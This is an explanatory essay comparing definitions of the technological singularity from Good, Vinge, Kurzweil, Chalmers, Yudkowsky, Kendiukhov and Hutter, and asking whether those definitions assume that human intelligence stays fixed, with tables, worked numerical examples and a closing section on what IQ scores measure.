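# Definitions of the technological singularity and what they assume about human intelligence

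## What do people mean by the technological singularity?

The technological singularity is a proposed turning point in history at which greater-than-human intelligence, or runaway technological change, would transform human life so much that past experience would be no guide to what follows. Most writers expect the change to come from artificial intelligence (AI), computer systems that do work that takes thought when people do it. Others expect it to come from improved human brains or from brains joined to computers. The idea dates from the 1950s and the name, in its present use, from 1983. In July 2026 Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who each run a company that builds AI, claimed that the singularity had arrived. Whether they were right depends heavily on the definition used.

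Several terms appear in nearly every account of the singularity. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Authors set different thresholds for it, so a claim about AGI means little unless the reader knows which threshold it uses. Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, which then build better ones, and an intelligence explosion is the steep rise in machine intelligence that this loop would produce. A timeline is a forecast of when a stated level of AI will arrive. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and forecasters want to know how fast it will be. A forecast can combine a short timeline with a slow takeoff, for example by putting AGI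 in 2030 and superintelligence in 2060.

### A remark and an argument

The word "singularity" first appears in this connection in *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), a memoir of the mathematician and computer pioneer, who had died the year before. Ulam briefly recalls a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live. These trends seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in the form people know. It is unclear whether the phrase is von Neumann's or Ulam's. The term comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally, for instance by growing without limit.

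In that sentence, Ulam doesn't mention thinking machines or compare anything with human intelligence. Just before it, he recalls von Neumann's worry that humanity might one day lose interest in abstract science and turn to entirely different things. Their conversation seems to have been about how technology in general would change the way people live and what they care about.

The link with machine intelligence came from the computing pioneer Alan Turing and his wartime colleague I. J. Good, a statistician. Muehlhauser (2012) quotes Turing's 1951 prediction that machine thinking, once started, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". In a 1959 text that Muehlhauser also quotes, Good imagined people using a sufficiently good machine to design a better one, at which point an "explosion" would follow. Good (1962) illustrated the idea with a machine that has the latent intelligence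 of a small lizard. If engineers could build that, they could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a small further percentage. They could educate the baby Newton, teach it how it works, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Good thought human scientists "might have to take a back seat".

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) gave the definition that nearly everyone since has quoted. A machine is ultraintelligent if it can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This is a higher bar than his baby Newton of 1962, which, once educated, would only match the best human minds. An ultraintelligent machine must far surpass them at everything, so a chess program that beats every grandmaster does not come close to qualifying.

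1. Suppose an ultraintelligent machine exists.
2. Designing machines is one of the intellectual activities at which it far surpasses people.
3. It can therefore design better machines than people can.
4. People designed the machine itself, so it can design something better than itself.
5. The better machine stands where the first one stood, with an even greater advantage, and the step repeats.

The result is the intelligence explosion, with human intelligence "left far behind". Good does not spell out the fourth step, but Chalmers supplies it in *The Singularity* (2010), a philosopher's reconstruction of the argument. Chalmers adds that the sequence follows only if each machine in turn does what it is capable of doing.

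The argument still has two gaps. First, the fifth step assumes that every gain in intelligence brings a comparable gain in the ability to design intelligence. Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis and regards it as the most crucial in the argument. Second, Good's definition compares the machine with one person at a time, but the third and fourth steps require it to outperform people working together, because no individual designs a computer alone. A machine could outthink any single engineer and still design worse chips than an industry of a hundred thousand engineers with its accumulated know-how. Good does require the machine to "far surpass" each person, and a wide enough margin might let it surpass the industry as well, but he doesn't specify how wide the margin must be.

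Good concluded from the intelligence explosion that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers omits this condition when he quotes the passage. Good also thought it more probable than not that such a machine would exist by the end of the twentieth century, but none did. He was more modest about what would come afterwards. He wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later machines, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

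### Superhuman intellect as the essence

That last thought, which Good mentions in passing, became central for Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. In a 1983 magazine article, he argued that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will pass through something like "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Ten years later he developed the idea for a NASA-sponsored symposium in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper better known as *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He expected technology to create entities of greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He thought any of several routes could produce them, including computers, networks, close links between people and computers, and improved biological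 brains.

Vinge's reason for calling the event a singularity concerns speed. Animals adapt to problems and sometimes invent things, but often no faster than natural selection can work. Humans can run through "what if" questions in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection can. An intelligence that ran such simulations faster still would differ from people roughly as much as people differ from the lower animals. It would also use its speed to create yet more intelligent successors, on a shorter time scale. Vinge therefore describes the singularity as "a point where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought science-fiction writers had felt this first. They had once set their most extravagant futures millions of years off, but now they found that careful extrapolation led to something unknowable in the near future.

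Vinge defines the singularity as the arrival of superhuman intelligence and treats unpredictability as its consequence. He remarks that von Neumann had apparently been thinking of normal progress, whereas for him "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he argues, there would be a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed, but no singularity.

A few pages later, however, Vinge uses "singularity" to mean the runaway growth of intelligence. He imagines how the singularity might fail to happen. Hardware performance levels off in the early 2000s because nobody manages to automate the design work. People are left with very powerful computers, but nothing "wakes up", and there is never "the intellectual runaway which is the essence of the Singularity". Crossing the human level and improving rapidly beyond it are different events, and Vinge could treat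 them as one only because he expected the second to follow the first almost at once. Someone who thinks that a superhuman machine might arrive and then improve slowly has to decide which event the word refers to.

The word "superhuman" is also ambiguous about whether speed alone is enough. Vinge separates weak superhumanity, which is a human-equivalent mind running very fast, from strong superhumanity, which would be better in kind. He doubts that a dog's mind run at enormous speed would reach a single human insight, even after a thousand years of doggy living, and he thinks the best guesses about life after the singularity come from considering the strong kind. Chalmers assumes that an increase in speed, with no other relevant change, is not an increase in intelligence. An emulated engineer who thinks a million times faster than her colleagues would therefore be superhuman in Vinge's weak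 sense, but for Chalmers her speed alone would not make her more intelligent than they are.

### Kurzweil's multiplication

The inventor Ray Kurzweil did more than anyone to popularize the word, and he uses it for a later event. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he extrapolates growth curves, above all the exponential rise in computing power per dollar, to predict human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

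Kurzweil expects a machine to equal a person sixteen years before the singularity. He dates the singularity to 2045 because he expects the machine intelligence created that year to be about a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005. He also expects people to merge with the machines, so the intelligence that multiplies would be largely their own. In his 2024 book, he uses "the singularity" to mean this merger.

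Someone who accepted all of Kurzweil's dates but used Vinge's older definition would expect the singularity not long after 2029, as soon as a machine surpassed the human level. That person and Kurzweil could agree about every technical development between now and 2045 and still date the singularity well over a decade apart. Much of the apparent disagreement over forecasts of the singularity is about definitions in this way, so no evidence about AI will settle it.

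### A ladder of human levels

By 2010 the argument had spent decades mostly outside universities, in popular books and on internet forums. Chalmers set out to state it with enough precision that an opponent would have to say which premise was false. For this he needed three rungs:

- AI is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is artificial intelligence more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
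- AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers's three levels are very unevenly spaced. The whole range of human ability above the average fits between AI and AI+, while the gap between AI+ and AI++ is as large as the gap between a mouse and a genius. Chalmers gives each level its own premise. The equivalence premise is that there will be AI before long. The extension premise is that if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after. The amplification premise is that if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after. Only the amplification premise describes Good's intelligence explosion.

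Chalmers supports the equivalence premise with two arguments. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine, which people should eventually be able to emulate. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it too. He supports the extension premise by noting that the methods behind computer products can usually be improved, so people will probably be able to improve whatever method produces a human-level system. He qualifies all three premises with the phrase "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to hold back.

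This definition allows for a slower singularity than the more dramatic versions do. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so a singularity in Chalmers's sense could unfold over a working lifetime. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he gave it a better than even chance before 2100. *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to 26 commentaries, tightens the definition slightly to "a rapid increase in intelligence to superintelligence", with each generation of systems creating a more intelligent one.

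Chalmers also noted that people use the word in at least three senses. In the loose sense, it means any ever-faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In a very strict sense, it means that speed and intelligence go to infinity. The strict sense draws on what he calls a speed explosion, which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff argued for in 1985. Suppose that a machine needs two years to design a successor that is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent. The successor needs only one year to do the same work, the next machine six months, and the next three, so the infinite series adds up to four years. Chalmers grants that physical limits rule out infinite speed and intelligence. He uses the word in a moderate sense, which he calls the core one, to mean an intelligence explosion by Good's mechanism, whether or not a speed explosion accompanies it.

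Chalmers acknowledges that his argument assumes intelligence exists and can be measured across people and machines on a single scale, which many researchers deny. He therefore restates the argument with two capacities in place of intelligence. A system with more of the first, G, is proportionately better at creating systems with G. The second, H, is something people care about, and it rises when G rises far enough. For example, G might be programming ability and H some kind of reasoning. If people can build a system with more G than they have themselves, G explodes and H rises with it.

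This means the argument no longer depends on whether general intelligence exists. But with G and H in place of intelligence, each capacity has its own "human level", so one has to ask separately for each whether machines have passed humans. A machine might be far above people in programming and below them in judgement, and an explosion in one need not bring an explosion in the other. Chalmers finds such a link more plausible for doing science than for being happy.

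### Attempts to sort the definitions

In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who helped found the field of AI safety, complained that people were mashing distinct theses into "Singularity paste". He separated three schools, each with a modest core claim and a stronger one.

The accelerating change school, to which Yudkowsky assigns Kurzweil, holds that technological change feeds on itself, so people who judge the future by the recent past will expect too little change. Its strong claim is that this change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, which let us predict with fair precision when AI will arrive. Vinge's event horizon school holds that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that a technology that improves on them will make the future different in kind. In the strong version, that future is absolutely unpredictable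 because predicting what a smarter mind would do requires being as smart, just as predicting the moves of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue requires playing at its level. The intelligence explosion school, which includes Good and Yudkowsky himself, holds that intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong version uses an analogy from nuclear physics to claim that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and that intelligence surges to superintelligence at the speed of transistors rather than neurons.

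The core claims support one another, but Yudkowsky argues that the strong claims tend to contradict one another. His example is somebody who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099. If the strong event horizon thesis is true, nobody can make that forecast, because it would require outguessing a superhuman mind. If the strong explosion thesis is true, the forecast is wrong, because Moore's law reflects designers who think at human speed, and the doubling will speed up once the designers are machines. The same objection can be made to his own school, since its claim that superhuman minds will rapidly advance to the limits of physics is also a prediction of what they will do, which the strong event horizon thesis rules out.

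Yudkowsky's scheme oversimplifies the writers it classifies a little. Vinge wrote about runaway as much as about unpredictability, and he offered guesses about the world after the singularity, so "absolutely unpredictable" overstates his view. The scheme is most useful for deciding what would count as evidence. A chart of steadily rising computer performance supports accelerating change but is barely relevant to the intelligence explosion, which needs evidence that smarter systems are better at making smarter systems. Yudkowsky also asks that a definition come with an argument. Some earlier enthusiasts had defined the singularity as the moment when technology develops fastest, just before it slows down. He replies that there may well be such a moment, but asks what follows from it.

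Eden (2016) concluded in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for a London think tank, that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of this century share three features: superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity. Superintelligence here means minds so far beyond human ones that IQ scores become meaningless. Acceleration is a rising rate of growth in some quantity. Discontinuity is a turning point in human history, most often compared to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which an outside observer can see nothing.

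The three features exclude some accounts, such as that of the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson. As Eden reports, Chaisson accepts acceleration and expects superintelligence, but he sees its arrival as one more step in a long cosmic series, no more important than earlier ones, so his account lacks a discontinuity. Still, the definitions agree less than the list of three shared features suggests. The quantity that accelerates is intelligence for Good, computing per dollar for Kurzweil, economic output for others, and for Chaisson the rate at which energy flows through a given mass. The discontinuity may last a few hours or several decades. Von Neumann's remark, which Eden treats as the origin of the term and the canonical statement of discontinuity, does not mention superintelligence. An earlier definition that Eden wrote with colleagues did not list superintelligence either, because they considered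 it implied. The three features also cover two futures that Eden calls diametrically opposed, one in which machines threaten human existence and one in which people themselves become superintelligent.

The economist Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, wanted a definition that he could put into an equation. He distinguishes a weak singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a strong singularity, in which machine intelligence approaches infinity in a finite time. In symbols, with *A*(*t*) for the level of AI at time *t*, the strong singularity comes at the moment *n* for which

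*A*(*t*) → ∞ as *t* → *n*.

Kendiukhov treats the infinity in the strong singularity as an idealisation that marks a change of regime, not as a claim that machines will become infinitely intelligent. Its attraction is that it avoids the argument over thresholds, since a quantity that goes to infinity passes every level anyone might propose. A strong singularity therefore implies a weak one, but a weak one can occur without a strong one. In Kendiukhov's illustrative calculation, AI equals human intelligence after about ten years, takes over the job of designing AI, and reaches the strong singularity about two years later. But if a designer's intelligence affects the rate of progress only logarithmically, so that each doubling of intelligence adds the same fixed amount to the rate, only the weak singularity occurs, because machine intelligence passes the human level and keeps growing ever faster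 without becoming infinite at any date.

Kendiukhov says that Good's passage anticipates the strong definition. That is doubtful. Good claimed that machines would leave human intelligence far behind, which needs no infinity, and Chalmers has the better reading when he places Good in the moderate sense and keeps the infinite one apart. (The weak singularity also has nothing to do with Vinge's weak superhumanity, in spite of the adjective. A machine can bring about a weak singularity by being better than people in kind.)

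### Smarter than which humans?

The table compares the main definitions. One comes from Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), who treat "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity" as names for the same chain of events.

| Definition | What triggers the singularity | What kind of change it is | Which humans it mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann, as Ulam reports him (1958) | Accelerating technology and changes in how people live | A break in history, after which human affairs cannot go on as before | "The race", with no measure of its intelligence |
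| Good (1965) | A machine that far surpasses people at all intellectual activities, machine design included | A self-reinforcing rise in machine intelligence | "Any man however clever" |
| Vinge (1993) | The creation of greater-than-human intelligence by any route | An intellectual runaway that makes old models of the future useless | Humans in general |
| Kurzweil (2005, 2024) | Exponential growth in computing and the merger of people with machines | An enormous multiplication of combined human and machine intelligence, dated to 2045 | Everyone alive in 2005, added together |
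| Chalmers (2010) | AI+ | An intelligence explosion that ends in AI++ | An average human for AI; the most intelligent human for AI+ and AI++ |
| Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) | Human-level AI | A fairly rapid chain of events leading to far more capable systems | "Biological humanity as a whole" |
| Kendiukhov (2020), weak | Machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence | The crossing of a line | Human intelligence as a single quantity |
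| Kendiukhov (2020), strong | In his model, AI takes over the design of AI | Growth towards infinity in a finite time | None in the definition; in his model the human level decides when AI takes over |

As the last column shows, every author except von Neumann measures machines against human intelligence, which later writers call a human baseline, but hardly any two use the same baseline. A machine that did better than nine adults in ten at every mental task would be well above Chalmers's threshold for AI, but it would be neither AI+ nor ultraintelligent. If it improved until it was modestly better than every living individual at everything, it would become AI+, and on the plainest reading of Vinge the singularity would have come. It still wouldn't meet Good's definition, which requires it to be far ahead. And it might do far worse than "biological humanity as a whole", which includes every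 laboratory and firm on Earth and has been designing machines together for a long time.

The phrase also leaves open when the people live. Good wrote "any man however clever" in 1965, when people calculated with slide rules and mainframes. He did not say whether he meant only the men of his own day or also those of 2045, who might have better schooling, altered brains, or help from an AI system. The standard is fixed if he meant the men of 1965, but it can rise as machines improve if he meant whoever is alive when the comparison is made. The same machine in the same year could therefore count as ultraintelligent on the first reading but not on the second.

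## Do the definitions assume that human intelligence stays the same?

Interpreting Good's phrase "any man" requires distinguishing a fixed baseline from fixed capacity. A fixed baseline is a measurement convention that compares machines with people as they were at a stated date, usually without AI tools. A moving baseline instead uses people as they are at the time of the comparison, with whatever tools or enhancements they have by then. Fixed capacity is the prediction that human cognitive ability will stay the same.

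A writer can measure machines against the people of 1965 while expecting people to become far more able, just as economists often state incomes in 1965 dollars without implying that prices stopped rising that year. A writer who believes that human capacity is fixed doesn't have to choose between the people of 1965 and those of a later date, because either baseline gives the same result.

Read closely, none of the main definitions requires human intelligence to stay the same. Several need a fixed level of human intelligence as a baseline for comparison, and at least two would stop making sense without one. Claims that the biological brain cannot improve much appear in the arguments around the definitions, not in the definitions themselves.

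### A crossing with invented numbers

Suppose human ability is 100 units today, and machine ability is 25 units and doubles every year. The units are invented, and no real test measures people and machines on such a scale. When machines catch up depends on how human ability changes in the meantime.

| What happens to human ability | Human ability after *t* years | Machines catch up after | Level at which they meet |
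|---|---|---|---|
| It stays the same, or the baseline is fixed at today's people | 100 | 2 years | 100 |
| It grows by 10 percent a year | 100 × 1.1^*t* | About 2.3 years | About 125 |
| It grows with the square root of machine ability | 100 × 2^(*t*/2) | 4 years | 400 |
| It grows in proportion to machine ability | 100 × 2^*t* | Never | None |

Growth of 10 percent a year would double human ability in a little over seven years, but it delays the crossing by only about four months because machine ability doubles every year. A much longer delay requires a link between human and machine ability, so that people become more able because machines do. With the square-root link, human ability doubles whenever machine ability quadruples, while with the proportional link, people always stay four times as able as machines.

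In general, if human ability grows as machine ability raised to the power *b*, machines overtake people after 2/(1 − *b*) years, or 20 years at *b* = 0.9. The difference in timing between a fixed and an improving human baseline is larger if a definition requires a wide margin. If "far surpass" means ten times as able, machines reach that point after about 5.3 years against a fixed baseline, but about 10.6 years against people whose ability grows as the square root of machine ability.

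The last row of the table shows that after ten years, machines would be 256 times as able as a person is today. Two observers could still disagree about whether machines had passed the human level, without either being wrong about any fact. An observer with a fixed baseline would say that machines passed it eight years earlier, while one with a moving baseline would say that they hadn't and never would.

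More able people would presumably build better machines sooner, so machine ability might double faster than once a year. The example leaves out this effect, which could matter a great deal.

### Good's clever man

A calculation in the 1965 paper suggests that Good had a fixed baseline in mind. To value an ultraintelligent machine, Good starts from an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes was worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and reasons that the machine must by definition be worth more. Keynes had died in 1946, so this calculation, at least, compares the machine with a person whose intelligence could no longer increase.

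Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, however, needs a baseline that moves with human intelligence. Suppose the best engineer of 1965 scores 100, and by 2045 biologists have produced engineers who score 1,500. These engineers build a machine that scores 1,000. It far surpasses any man of 1965, so on the fixed reading it is ultraintelligent. But its builders are still better designers, so it doesn't follow that the machine can design something better than itself, and it isn't the last invention anyone need make. The argument works only if the machine surpasses the people available to design machines when it arrives. Good's "any man however clever" therefore makes most sense if it refers to whoever is alive at the time.

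On that reading, the definition allows human ability to rise by any amount before the first ultraintelligent machine exists. Good's prediction that human intelligence would then be "left far behind" assumes only that people improve more slowly than the machines. In the square-root case, human ability grows about a thousandfold in 20 years, and machines are still ahead by a factor of 256.

This might not have worried Good, because he expected machines to cross the human range quickly. He thought it would be uneconomical to build a machine with only ordinary intellectual attainments, but if engineers could do it, he considered it fairly probable that they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. If he was right, a modest improvement in human intelligence would make little difference to when machines surpass the best human minds.

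### Enhanced people as the singularity

Vinge's definition allows for human intelligence to increase, because people are part of three of his four routes to the singularity. In one route, computers would become superhumanly intelligent by themselves. In the others, networks might "wake up" together with their users, or people might become superhuman through close interfaces with computers or through biology. Vinge thought that improving people, which he called intelligence amplification, was very likely a much easier road to superhumanity than pure AI. He reasoned that human beings already embody solutions to the hardest design problems, and that building on those ought to be easier than working out what people are and then constructing a machine that is all of that.

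He suggested projects to pursue the idea, including opening chess tournaments to teams of people and computers and studying the internet as a combined human and machine tool. He thought that the internet was advancing faster than anything else on his list and might produce the singularity first. In the best future he could imagine, humans "would become their own successors", and those who chose to remain unaltered, whom he called the stay-behinds, would be treated well.

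Vinge's definition requires a fixed baseline, so "superhuman" has to mean superior to unenhanced people. If enhanced people counted simply as the humans of their day, they would be at the human level by definition, however intelligent they became, and the interface and biology routes could never produce anyone superhuman. Vinge reports a reviewer's worry that amplification would create "a rather sinister elite", and in that case the people who remained unenhanced could serve as the baseline. But that baseline would disappear once everyone was enhanced, and the singularity would no longer count as having happened, which Vinge can't have meant. His definition is also incompatible with the belief that human capacity must stay fixed, because the interface and biology routes depend on raising it.

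Vinge doesn't say how far a person with tools must exceed natural intelligence to count as superhuman. He says that every improvement in people's access to information is in some sense an increase over natural intelligence, and that in 1993 a person with a PhD and a good computer workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test in existence. He obviously didn't think that the singularity had arrived in 1993, so a person with tools can exceed natural intelligence without being superhuman in the sense he wanted. His wording, that users "may reasonably be considered" superhumanly intelligent, leaves the threshold to judgement.

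Yudkowsky goes further than Vinge by describing an intelligence explosion in which humans improve their own intelligence. In his post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he says that humans made smarter by brain-computer interfaces would probably design the next generation of those interfaces. Each generation of users would then be better at improving the next. His baseline is "the smartest existing humans", meaning people alive before the process starts. Because rising human capacity drives the explosion in this version, an account that held human capacity fixed could not describe it.

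### Kurzweil's fixed brain and growing person

Kurzweil (2005) comes closest to assuming that human intelligence stays the same. In *A singularity q + a*, a set of questions and answers about his book, he writes that machine intelligence doubles in capability each year "whereas our biological intelligence is essentially fixed in capacity". He says the singularity comes when technical progress is so fast that "unenhanced human intelligence will be unable to follow it".

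The word "unenhanced" makes it true almost by definition that intelligence stays fixed, since a person whose brain improved substantially would no longer be unenhanced. It also limits the claim to people without enhancements. Kurzweil expects most of a person's intelligence to be nonbiological by the 2030s, supplied by tiny robots in the bloodstream and brain. Someone enhanced this way might follow the progress without difficulty. The publisher's description of Kurzweil's 2024 book also says that by 2045 people will connect their brains to AI and enhance "our intelligence a millionfold". So Kurzweil assumes that the biological brain stays nearly fixed while the person's overall capacity grows enormously.

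Kurzweil's argument doesn't depend much on the brain being fixed, either. He expects biotechnology to let people reprogram their genes, mainly against disease and ageing, and says that perfecting human biology "will only get us so far". If machines double in ability every year, a one-off doubling of human ability would delay any given ratio of machine to human ability by one year, and a hundredfold improvement would delay it by less than seven. The yearly doubling is more likely to be the weak point, because Kurzweil takes it from measures such as computing power per dollar, and a computer with twice the power need not be twice as intelligent.

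Kurzweil needs a fixed baseline. His billionfold figure for 2045 is a multiple of all human intelligence "today", meaning 2005. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he likewise compares the machines of 2100 with "unaided human intelligence". If he instead compared the machine intelligence of 2045 with all human intelligence in 2045, the billionfold difference would disappear. By then, on his account, people will have merged with the machines, so most of the machine intelligence would be part of human intelligence. Since a part can't be larger than the whole, the ratio would stay below one, and his figures would no longer show a singularity even though the change he describes was taking place.

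Even with a fixed baseline, Kurzweil has to choose which multiple of it marks the singularity. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary of the book's argument by the research group AI Impacts, reports that he rejects the early 2030s as a date because he thinks the events of those years won't yet expand "our intelligence" profoundly enough. He thinks a billionfold yearly addition will. The billion is thus his judgement about when an expansion counts as profound, and "our" shows again that he is describing a growth in human capacity.

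### Definitions that need people only at the start

A definition can also set the threshold for an explosion without referring to humans. Good's 1959 version, which Stafforini reproduces on a website of quotations, requires only a machine "good enough" to design a better one. People build the first machine, but their intelligence doesn't affect the process after that. Good expected the machines to take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody to need to work. Kendiukhov's strong singularity, in which machine intelligence approaches infinity in a finite time, is similar. The human level helps determine when AI takes over its own design, but machine intelligence would then exceed any human level, whether people stay the same or improve at any finite rate.

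Even in these cases, human ability affects when the process begins. The *FAI FAQ draft*, a list of frequently asked questions about AI that its writer posted on a forum for comment, has the explosion start when a machine surpasses human skill at designing AI and can improve itself faster and better than people can. If people become better designers, a machine needs longer to surpass them. But better designers also build better machines, which could bring the start forward. The definition leaves open which effect would be larger.

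One commenter on the draft called the comparison between machines and unmodified humans "silly and irrelevant" because people have used computers to design computers for decades. In the commenter's view, the machine's share of the work rises gradually, and there is no day on which computers reach the human level and suddenly take off.

This is a good objection to using a fixed baseline to predict when an explosion starts, because the machine has to be a better designer than an engineer with her software, as in the argument about Good's paper. It is a weaker objection to using a fixed baseline to measure how much the world has changed. Vinge wants to know when minds will exist that people like those of 1993 couldn't predict or understand, and such minds would be just as strange to those people if the minds had developed gradually out of a partnership between humans and machines.

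### Inside and outside the acceleration

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter defines a singularity as an infinite change of an observable quantity in finite time. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), he considers how this change would look to two kinds of observer. Outsiders are ordinary biological humans living at the usual speed. Insiders are software minds, possibly including scans of human brains, in a simulated world that runs on ever faster computers.

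For a while, the outsiders can record what the insiders do and study it in slow motion, though they fall further behind. Later their equipment can't keep up, and they can measure only coarse statistical properties, as a physicist does with a gas. Hutter doubts that they would still connect what they see with intelligence, because an advanced society has good reasons to compress its information, and perfectly compressed information looks exactly like random noise. The outsiders would notice a speedup and perhaps some increase in intelligence, but never infinite intelligence.

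The insiders may notice even less. Suppose the extra computing power speeds up their minds and surroundings equally. Nothing will seem to change for them unless they can look out at the real world, which will appear to slow down. The speed explosion in Chalmers's account, in which the steps take two years, one year, six months and so on, can illustrate this if each step only doubles the speed. Each step lasts two years by the insiders' clocks, so after ten steps they have lived through 20 ordinary years. On the outsiders' clocks, only about four years have passed, and the infinitely many remaining steps will fit into the next day and a half. The insiders have an endless future ahead and no particular reason to call any moment in it a singularity.

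This result depends on the minds and their surroundings speeding up equally. If only the minds accelerate, each has more time to think about each observation, and its decisions should improve. If the extra computing power goes into creating more minds, no individual becomes faster or more intelligent, although the society as a whole might. Hutter admits that his scenarios are caricatures and that a real virtual world would contain a mixture of fast and slow minds. He still concludes that an intelligence explosion might be unobservable, comparing it to a tree that falls in a forest with nobody there to hear it.

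Hutter's two groups correspond roughly to the two baselines. The outsiders haven't changed, so they represent a fixed baseline, but they lose the ability to make the comparison. The insiders use a moving baseline, which hides the change, as in the last row of the table of invented numbers. To keep a fixed baseline useful, a forecaster therefore needs a scale that still works when the people at its lower end can no longer understand what they are measuring.

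Hutter suggests a scale of this kind. It scores any agent between zero and one by its expected success at reaching goals, averaged over all possible environments, with more weight on simpler ones. The definition doesn't mention humans, but the scale has a maximum, and nobody knows how far below it people are. Hutter doubts they are close but says he can't rule it out. If they were, no machine could be incomprehensibly more intelligent than a person on either baseline.

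Like Kurzweil, Hutter holds that the biological brain is limited. He writes that its cognitive capacity "is bounded and cannot explode", which still allows some improvement. He grants that the capacity of a brain with technology attached might explode, but says the explosion would occur in the artificial part. That part would eventually make the biological part superfluous, and by then the person would have become an insider.

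Vinge and Kurzweil could accept this description of events and still call it an increase in human intelligence. Kurzweil defines humans as "the species that seeks — and succeeds — in going beyond our limitations", so for him a person whose thinking happens mostly in circuitry is still human. Hutter counts that person with the machines. Whether human capacity has grown or machines have replaced it therefore depends in this case on who still counts as human, which can't be determined by measuring intelligence.

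### Which definitions presuppose what

The classification below is an interpretation of each author's wording, and some entries are open to dispute, especially Good's.

| Definition | Human baseline | Human capacity | What it presupposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann, as Ulam reports him (1958) | None | No assumption | Neither |
| Good (1959) | None, only a machine "good enough" to design a better one | No assumption | Neither |
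| Good (1965) | Moving, if his argument is to work | Can grow, but more slowly than machines once the explosion starts | Neither |
| Vinge (1993) | Fixed at unenhanced people | Can grow, and its growth can be the singularity | Only a fixed baseline |
| Kurzweil (2005) | Fixed at all human intelligence in 2005 | Brain nearly fixed, merged person not | Only a fixed baseline |
| Yudkowsky (2007) | Fixed at "the smartest existing humans" | Can grow, and can drive the explosion | Only a fixed baseline |
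| Hutter (2012), singularity | None | Brain bounded, in his argument but not in the definition | Neither |
| Kendiukhov (2020), strong | None | No assumption | Neither |

"Fixed capacity" does not appear in the last column because even Kurzweil and Hutter, who make claims about the limits of the brain, could drop those claims without changing what they mean by a singularity, though they would have to change some of their predictions. If biological brains could improve as fast as computers, Kurzweil's unenhanced people would still fall behind, but people might not need to merge with machines to keep up.

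Some definitions don't fit into the table because they include a human level but no date. Chalmers's AI+ has to exceed "the most intelligent human", and Kendiukhov's weak singularity has to exceed human intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms "the best human brains" in every significant cognitive domain. The word "brains" suggests that he is leaving tools out, but it's unclear whether he would count the brains of 2100, which biologists may have altered by then. Muehlhauser and Salamon's "biological humanity as a whole" excludes people who are partly machine but might include people with better genes or better schooling.

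These undated definitions are compatible with fixed human capacity but don't require it. They work well enough as long as people change slowly, because the fixed and moving readings then give nearly the same date, as in the example with 10 percent growth. If human ability rose along with machine ability, the two readings would give dates years apart, and a forecaster using one of these definitions would have to say which people she meant.

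## How much could human brains be improved, and how soon?

Leaving AI tools aside, people change slowly enough for undated definitions such as Chalmers's AI+ to work. Average scores on intelligence tests rose by about 30 points over the twentieth century, so human ability, or at least the part that tests measure, isn't fixed. But scores have stopped rising or have fallen in several countries. The biological methods that might raise ability much further either don't work yet or work on embryos, so they would take more than 25 years to produce more capable researchers.

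### What an IQ score measures

An intelligence test produces a raw score, such as the number of puzzles a person solves in the time allowed. To turn raw scores into IQs, the publisher gives the test to a large sample of people of similar age, ranks them, and spreads the ranks over a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15. About two-thirds of people therefore have IQs between 85 and 115. A person with an IQ of 115 did better than about 84 percent of the sample, and a person with an IQ of 130 did better than about 98 percent.

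IQ is a ranking written as a number. It has no true zero, and its points aren't units of ability the way centimetres are units of height, so a person with an IQ of 140 isn't twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70. Nobody can say whether the step from 100 to 115 adds as much thinking power as the step from 130 to 145.

IQ scores also lose their meaning at the very high end. On a bell curve, only about one person in ten billion scores above 195, which is fewer than one among everyone alive. No group of people exists to define an IQ of 250, which is a problem for enthusiasts who promise gains of a hundred points or more.

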